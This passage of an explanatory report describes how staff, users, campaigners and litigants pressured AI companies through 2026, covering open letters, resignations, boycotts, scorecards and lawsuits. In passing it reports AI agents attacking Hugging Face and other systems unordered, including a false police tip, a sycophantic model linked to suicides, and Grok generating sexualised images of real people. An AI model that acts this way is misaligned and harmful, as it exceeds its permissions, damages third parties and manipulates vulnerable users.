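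The staff had more help this time. Human rights groups campaigned against the app, Vice-President Mike Pence publicly told Google to stop, and Google's own privacy team objected to the way the project had obtained search data. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but few outsiders would have known about Dragonfly if insiders had not talked to The Intercept.

Google has been much less accommodating since the Maven letter. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Some of the protesters had occupied offices, which gave Google a reason to fire them that it did not have with the employees who signed the Maven letter. Nimbus is also a much larger contract, worth $1.2 billion shared between Google and Amazon, while leaked emails put the initial value of Google's Maven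 work at about $15 million.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had already offered Altman a job and promised one to everyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member who had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

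No other group of AI employees has won as much as quickly as the OpenAI staff who demanded Sam Altman's return as CEO in November 2023. Microsoft had offered them jobs, nearly all of them were willing to accept, and OpenAI would have lost almost all its staff if the board had refused their demand.

The employees' demand also served their financial interests. Investors were preparing a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put it at risk. By contrast, a researcher who asks a company to delay a profitable model is asking colleagues to give up money, or at least wait for it.

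The letter also shows that employee power does not necessarily make a company more cautious. It restored a chief executive against the wishes of the board that oversaw him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that several of the staff best known for worrying about safety, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike, appear not to have signed, although Leike called on the board to resign. All three had left by the following May.

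### Letters on military use in 2026

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" in response. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both to resist.

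Organising across two rivals was sensible. A company can answer its own staff's demands by saying that a competitor will take the contract instead, but that argument is weaker if the competitor's staff are making the same demands.

Employee pressure did not stop OpenAI from reaching an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. After criticism from staff and the public, the company added wording that barred the intentional surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying the company should have deliberated longer over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In April, several hundred Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. The Information reported soon afterwards that Google had signed a classified agreement anyway.

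The staff therefore got a change in one contract's wording, whereas the 2018 contract was cancelled. A thousand people are a small fraction of Google's workforce. The companies had also just seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing, so saying no carried a risk for them that it had not carried in 2018.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees across the industry warned in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

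The statement came out on 28 July 2026 with more than 1,100 names. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total had passed 1,200. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi explained that the request was modest. The signatories wanted governments to prepare ways of slowing down in case it became necessary, so people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already needed could all sign.

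Managers could sign too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both did. So did Amodei, according to an AFP report, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. It was therefore more a public signal to other companies and to Washington than a demand by staff on their bosses. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A company that fears slowing down alone has some reason to be less afraid if it knows its rivals' researchers are worried too.

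In early September, Anthropic mentioned the letter when it announced temporary changes to its own pace. It said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed, and that it would soon explain how it planned to contribute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

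On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan in three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
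- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed the same day and promised the same access for evaluators, though OpenAI's eventual terms fell short of that. Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman also said that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown.

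Anthropic took its most concrete step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which he said that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

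### How much credit the letter deserves

The signatories can claim some influence on these events. Anthropic cited their letter before it acted, and Amodei borrowed their phrase "pacing the frontier" for his plan and linked it to their website. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in the weeks before 12 September, which fits staff having pushed for it.

But the executives gave other reasons. Amodei wrote in his essay that two things changed his mind, AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Altman said that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had also called for a slowdown in early June, before the attack and the letter. And several of the people who made the later decisions had signed the letter themselves, so it may have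 reflected what they already thought.

The signatories made their request to the US government and did not ask any company to delay a training run. The government has done a little of what they wanted. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident hotline with China and with recommending evaluators inside companies, but neither is a tool for controlling the pace of AI research across countries.

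Most likely, the attack and the speed of recent progress gave executives their reasons for the November delay, and the letter made it easier to act on those reasons in public. Outsiders cannot test this because the companies' internal discussions are private. The evidence does not support the claim that the letter caused the delay.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison measures how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, not how much later dangerous AI arrives.

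The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay.

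Lifland's group is more hopeful about another of Anthropic's commitments, which is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. The group estimates that keeping to this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two".

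These estimates all come from one model of how AI development will speed up, and they are very uncertain. They also include only the time gained. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the benefit could be much larger than that of a three-day delay alone.

It is difficult to check whether the company uses them that way. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. It also notes that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". It accepts that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. However, the prospectus date means that the company decided on the delay at least five weeks before announcing it, so the criticism it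 faced in November cannot have caused the decision.

### Resigning in public

One person can rarely make a company change by leaving, but a well-known researcher's explanation can attract attention that an anonymous quotation would not.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on how to control AI more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of what the company had. He asked OpenAI to become "safety-first" and told colleagues to act with the seriousness their work deserved. Altman agreed that there was much more to do. OpenAI closed the team the same week and spread its work across the company. Later that month it created its Safety and Security Committee, and Leike joined Anthropic. The committee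 may have been partly a response to Leike, though it was not what he had asked for.

Two AI researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times. She argued that people tell the chatbot very private things, and that advertising would give the company a growing incentive to exploit them. She suggested alternatives, such as having business customers subsidise free users, or giving an independent body binding authority over how the company uses personal data. OpenAI promised that advertising would not affect the chatbot's answers, and went ahead with it. Hitzig's proposals were the most practical that any of these people made, but they threatened a new source of income for the company.

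Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, published his farewell letter to colleagues. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter spread widely online, but he gave no examples and did not ask Anthropic to do anything, so the company had no specific charge to answer. Later that month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind. There is no sign that the two events were connected.

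Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was better timed. Coxon had spent three years pretraining models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which had seemed the more cautious of the two. On 8 September 2026 Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people developing AI sincerely believe it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Amodei's essay came out four days later, but given its length it was probably already under way, and it does not mention Coxon among its reasons. Alberto thinks the resignation still helped by making the public and the industry more receptive to Amodei's argument.

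By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit the company. Robinson called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson would know how closely the published reports matched the tests behind them, so specific examples, if Robinson's contract allowed them, would have been more useful than a general criticism of the culture.

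Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has published warnings as video testimonies. Publishing several together makes it harder for a company to dismiss any one speaker as disgruntled. Like the resignation letters, though, the testimonies are limited because viewers cannot check a general warning and the company can respond with a general assurance.

### Should people who worry about safety stay?

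On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". People who share this view think that safety staff lend respectability to companies that will overrule them when it matters. They also point out that much safety research makes models more reliable and so easier to sell, which speeds up the AI race.

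Others think that leaving wastes an opportunity. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models, argues that people can change more from inside a company than by protesting outside it, because they can fix problems directly and managers listen to colleagues who have been useful. On this view, executives may stop consulting a researcher who embarrasses them, so researchers should criticize their company publicly only when the issue justifies losing that influence.

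Employees who raise concerns internally have had mixed results. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns that its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. People outside the company did not have the model, so they could not have raised these concerns in time. But the two employees who reportedly warned of poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had no success. The researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn said they had mostly worked through internal channels and authorised contacts, but they still lost their access.

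Departures also leave fewer critics inside a company, as Hirschman described. Transformer counted eight safety-minded staff who had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, two of whom the company had fired. Of the ten researchers and managers credited on a Superalignment announcement the previous December, only three were still there. But the group that left OpenAI around 2021, including Amodei, founded Anthropic, which he presents as proof that people who leave can pull the whole industry towards better practices. Critics reply that Anthropic has also made the race faster, and Amodei himself concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

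Whether resigning does more good than staying depends largely on the employee's job. Someone who can block a release, or who runs the tests that decide it, gives up authority by leaving, and their replacement may be less careful. Someone who makes models more capable has less reason to stay, because their work adds to the danger they fear, and losing them hurts the company more than losing a safety researcher whose advice it ignores. A person who has no influence over decisions but has specific information they can lawfully disclose may do more good outside.

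Joining an outside evaluator is a compromise between inside access and independence. METR's staff can now see part of what happens inside Anthropic without depending on it for their salaries or shares, and they were able to tell the public that its progress had doubled in speed. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow that progress, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

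## What can users, campaigners and litigants do from outside?

People outside an AI company can impose consequences for its decisions, even though they can't refuse to build its models and few ever see a confidential document. Customers can switch to a rival, campaigners can damage the reputation the company relies on to recruit staff and win political support, and litigants can force it to defend itself in court. The effect on the company depends on how many people take part.

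### Public concern and everyday use

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, when Pew first asked the question. Another 10% were more excited than concerned. Most of the rise in concern came in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Americans worry more than people in most of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, where the median share of mostly concerned people was 34%.

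The polls from autumn 2026 suggest that the unease has not faded, since large majorities thought that AI was developing too fast and that the companies were doing too little to prevent harm. It is easy to agree with a pollster when a question mentions no downside, though, so questions that include a trade-off are more informative. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 80% said yes.

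The same public uses AI often. In Pew's 2025 survey, 62% of US adults said they interacted with it at least several times a week. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Some people have little choice, because their employer or phone supplies the tool. A worried subscriber also knows that cancelling one $20-a-month subscription will change nothing. So the useful test of public concern is what happens when many customers object at once.

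### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. One of them, GPT-4o, had a warm and flattering manner, and some users had come to treat it as a friend. Many complained on Reddit and X, and many threatened to cancel their subscriptions. On 8 August Altman promised to restore the model for paying subscribers, and it was back within a week.

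OpenAI could reverse this decision easily because GPT-4o already existed and restoring it required only some computing capacity. The complaints also came from paying users. On 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did so despite a petition to keep the model, signed by thousands of people.

Customer protests in August 2025 probably made ChatGPT less safe. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) recounts that OpenAI had tried to make GPT-4o less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) but reversed course after customers protested. It also describes lawsuits from families who blame the model for suicides and other harm. Customers push for what they like about a product, which can be quite different from what a safety researcher would ask for.

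### Cancelling ChatGPT over the Pentagon agreement

QuitGPT, the largest consumer campaign against an AI developer so far, began early in 2026 as a boycott over a large political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It grew rapidly over military use after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government had turned against Anthropic for refusing similar terms.

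The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February compared with the day before, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 51%. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that day. QuitGPT's organisers soon claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part, but they counted people who had shared the campaign online or signed its pledge as well as those who had cancelled.

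On 2 March Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and published the added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. He also said the Defense Department had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service without a further change to the contract. OpenAI kept the contract, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the wording left the government too much room because agencies often describe their collection of Americans' data as incidental.

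The lost subscriptions alone can hardly explain this. If all 1.5 million participants had been paying $20 a month, and many were not, OpenAI would have lost about $360 million a year, less than 2% of the annual revenue of more than $20 billion that its finance chief had reported in January. But its own staff were also protesting, and every user who left for Claude was rewarding a competitor for having refused. OpenAI also had reason to fear that the departures would continue.

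A boycott of this kind depends on users having an alternative. It also works better against OpenAI, which has a very large consumer business, than against Anthropic, which said in 2025 that business customers brought in about 80% of its revenue. A company that has built Claude into its software can't remove it quickly.

### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, users of X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or less clothing, and would post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

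X first responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to the victims because it turned an abusive feature into a paid one. Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and California's attorney general announced another investigation on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok on the platform from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

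The public outcry was enough to produce the weak measure of 9 January, but the stronger one came only after two countries had cut off access and regulators could threaten serious fines. Victims and journalists share the credit with the regulators, who were reacting to evidence they had collected in public. The change was also incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok some weeks later and found that it would still produce sexualised images even when told that the people shown had not consented.

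### Scorecards

Few customers have time to read a safety framework, so campaigners also grade the companies. The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. Its staff collect public documents and send the companies an optional questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then grades each company on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

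In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI and Meta a D, and the Chinese developers a D or worse. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", meaning plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people.

A bad grade does a company no direct harm, but it matters if a journalist, a recruit or a legislator uses it, or if managers dislike ranking below a rival. Scorecards also make omissions visible, because a blank answer appears next to a competitor's full one. The institute's table on whistleblowing policies exposed such gaps while AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish those policies. However, graders mostly see what companies choose to publish, so a company can improve its mark by writing better documents without becoming any safer. There is little evidence that a grade alone has changed a decision about a model. xAI replied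 "Legacy media lies", in what seemed to be an automated message, when Reuters asked about its D grade.

### Open letters by public figures

Famous signatories attract coverage, and a large number of them makes it hard for a company to dismiss a concern as eccentric. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement contained no specific demands, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it.

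CAIS organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. It concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". Its organisers published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading.

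At least 80 prominent people had signed at launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and CAIS counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Glashow (physics), the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that this unusual alliance joined researchers who fear AI with accelerationists, who want it built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, also signed.

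Several of their charges are easy to check. In February 2026, Anthropic did drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company also told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, presenting as a commercial advantage the same process it describes as dangerous. CAIS also alleged that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI bills in California and New York, but the record there is more mixed, since Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

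Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement, although his institute's index had ranked Anthropic joint first, with a grade of C+, less than a year earlier. The two judgments are compatible, because the best grade can still be a poor one. But campaigners do have to choose between praising the most careful company, which encourages others to copy it, and condemning it, which denies the whole industry a respectable example.

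The timing brought publicity but left little chance of affecting the sale. The statement appeared on the day Anthropic was due to set its share price, after the large investors had placed their orders, and the shares rose on their first day. The statement also contained no specific request. If its signatories had asked Anthropic to restore the pause commitment, for example, everyone could have seen whether it complied. By contrast, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and its allies wrote to OpenAI in March asking it to withdraw a California ballot initiative on child safety that they thought would limit families' right to sue.

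### Listing-day protests and Anthropic's answer

Before the listing, police arrested five people at a November protest against it, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. On 19 November, the first trading day, demonstrators gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and near the Nasdaq in New York. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had attracted much attention in September, spoke at the headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI. "We're here because this technology is threatening our lives," he said, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The demonstrations got three sentences in a long article about the share sale.

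A protest like this costs a company almost nothing. It can make staff uncomfortable on their way to work, and it gives reporters pictures and quotations when they are already writing about the company. Without Coxon, the protest might not have made the Journal's story at all. More extreme protests have not obviously done better. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter spent weeks on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI, but it did not stop.

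Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's questions about the statement, and it does not appear to have answered the charges one by one since. Amodei addressed the general issue on the day of the listing. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that, before ringing the opening bell, he said an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company since its founding. He also promised to pace the training and release of models for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* recounts a television interview in which he compared the company to a driver who could go 200 miles an hour but was choosing to go 90.

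None of this dealt with the February policy change or the lobbying. Anthropic had already planned the training delay that Amodei announced eleven days later. If the criticism does hurt Anthropic, it will probably do so through recruitment. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described Anthropic as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, and many of its early employees came from that movement.

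### Lawsuits by families and states

A company that ignores a lawsuit, unlike one that ignores a letter, risks losing by default. Defending a lawsuit takes money and executives' time. If the case survives the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, which employees can't do by disclosing what they know. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, a judge has already ordered the release of conversations that OpenAI wanted to keep sealed.

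The strongest cases concern harm that has already happened to someone. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The company announced parental controls within about a week and released them at the end of September. OpenAI may already have been working on them, but the lawsuit and its press coverage clearly affected the timing.

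State attorneys general can ask for broader orders on behalf of the public. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June 2026 for misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, asked the judge in September to stop the company developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

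After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had further safeguards. Altman attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack, so Florida deserves little of the credit.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in the San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative (a child safety group) and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

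The nonprofits want the court to make two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. The other would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research aimed at building more capable systems.

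The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff can therefore use it to enforce other laws, including some that private citizens can't sue under directly. A court can order the company to stop the practice and return money it took unfairly, but it can't award damages.

The plaintiffs argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community's health or interferes with its use of property. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they rely on three state policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, forbidding businesses to create a nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. They also cite a California law that stops a developer from defending itself by saying that the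 AI caused the harm autonomously. That law matters for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which no employee ordered.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The complaint also lists attacks and intrusions by AI agents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote people who resigned. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* notes that they cite David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, who called the risks "much larger" than a single nuclear power station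 melting down. Employees who go public may therefore help a lawsuit without knowing about it.

The plaintiffs first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, when California's voters tightened the law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice being challenged. This is why the groups claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI risks. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, provided that the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit. The companies will probably reply that some of these groups campaign against AI anyway.

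A judge may also hesitate to impose by injunction a freeze that no legislature has passed. In SB 53, California's legislature chose to make developers publish and follow safety frameworks. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The plaintiffs can correctly answer that SB 53 does not permit developers to create a nuisance, but courts applying the Unfair Competition Law sometimes decline to settle complicated policy questions.

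The evidence is also uneven across the defendants, whom a judge has to consider separately. It is strongest against OpenAI, whose agents harmed another company. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of real control problems increasingly persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs confuse not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. He considers the freeze much harder to win than the argument that the risks are serious. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were already sceptical in September about suing over a disaster that has not yet happened.

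Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to write the order. There is no agreed way to measure whether one model is "more capable" than another, since a new model may be better at coding and worse at something else. If the baseline includes unreleased models, the order might still let the companies release the internal systems that worried the employees who spoke to Axios. If it includes only released models, the companies would have to stop work on models they have already trained. Competitors in China and every American developer outside the five could continue their work.

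For these reasons the plaintiffs are unlikely to get the freeze. If a judge rejects the companies' first attempts to have the case dismissed, the plaintiffs could still ask for internal safety tests and emails, though the companies would ask the court to keep most of that material confidential. A narrower order, such as one requiring particular safeguards before agents get internet access, would be easier for a judge to define and enforce.

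Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to answer after receiving the complaint, so the first formal replies are due in mid-December 2026 at the earliest. No ruling has been reported.

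## What has research found about when exposure and pressure work?

Frontier AI developers are too few and too new for anyone to calculate how often pressure changes their conduct. Researchers have measured the effects of pressure in older industries, where they can compare hundreds of frauds or thousands of factories. Most of that work concerns conduct that was already illegal, so it applies less directly to risky but legal conduct by AI developers.

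### Who uncovers wrongdoing, and what it costs them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined shareholder lawsuits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. Removing weak and dismissed cases left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

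Employees exposed 17% of those 152 frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. The SEC, whose job includes catching securities fraud, exposed 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, probably because reporters gain most from exposing a big scandal. These figures may understate employees' role, since a secret tip to a reporter would count as the newspaper's discovery.

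Employees' advantage over outsiders in finding fraud comes mostly from access. An employee can come across a fraud during ordinary work, while an outsider has to go looking for it. That advantage should be at least as large at an AI company, where outsiders cannot examine unreleased models at all.

Employees exposed 27 of the 152 cases and hid their identity in 37% of them. Of the 17 whose names became known, 14 (82%) said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not speak up again.

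Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries, and health care did not have a higher share of frivolous suits. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection against retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, though their data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work. The finding is still discouraging for AI legislation modelled on that law, such as SB 53, which protects whistleblowers but offers them no reward.

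Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. They recorded 58 facts about each case, giving a range where the sources were unclear. The cases covered 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside it. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. The organisation retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases, most often through harassment or dismissal, and at least 13% of the whistleblowers received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

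At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, often mixed with others. At least a third also held a grudge, so a company that points to an employee's resentment has not shown that the allegation is false. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although only four people had used a procedure that could have paid them. The most common things that had held people back were social pressure, fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on the report.

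These figures don't give the odds for an AI researcher considering disclosure. The sample contains only well-known cases, and whistleblowers are more likely to become well known if their employer punishes them. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, far fewer than in the fraud cases, probably because people who stay anonymous rarely appear on such lists. The sample also leaves out employees whose manager listened and fixed the problem, as does AIWI's collection of AI cases.

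### What follows a report

Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched employees' allegations from US government records with enforcement cases over false financial reporting. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and their staff paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. Employees may be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds, which would explain part of the difference in penalties.

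An employee's allegation can also change a company's later behaviour. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies whose employees had made allegations with similar companies that had faced none. The accused companies became less likely to misreport their finances and took fewer aggressive tax positions, and the effect lasted at least two years.

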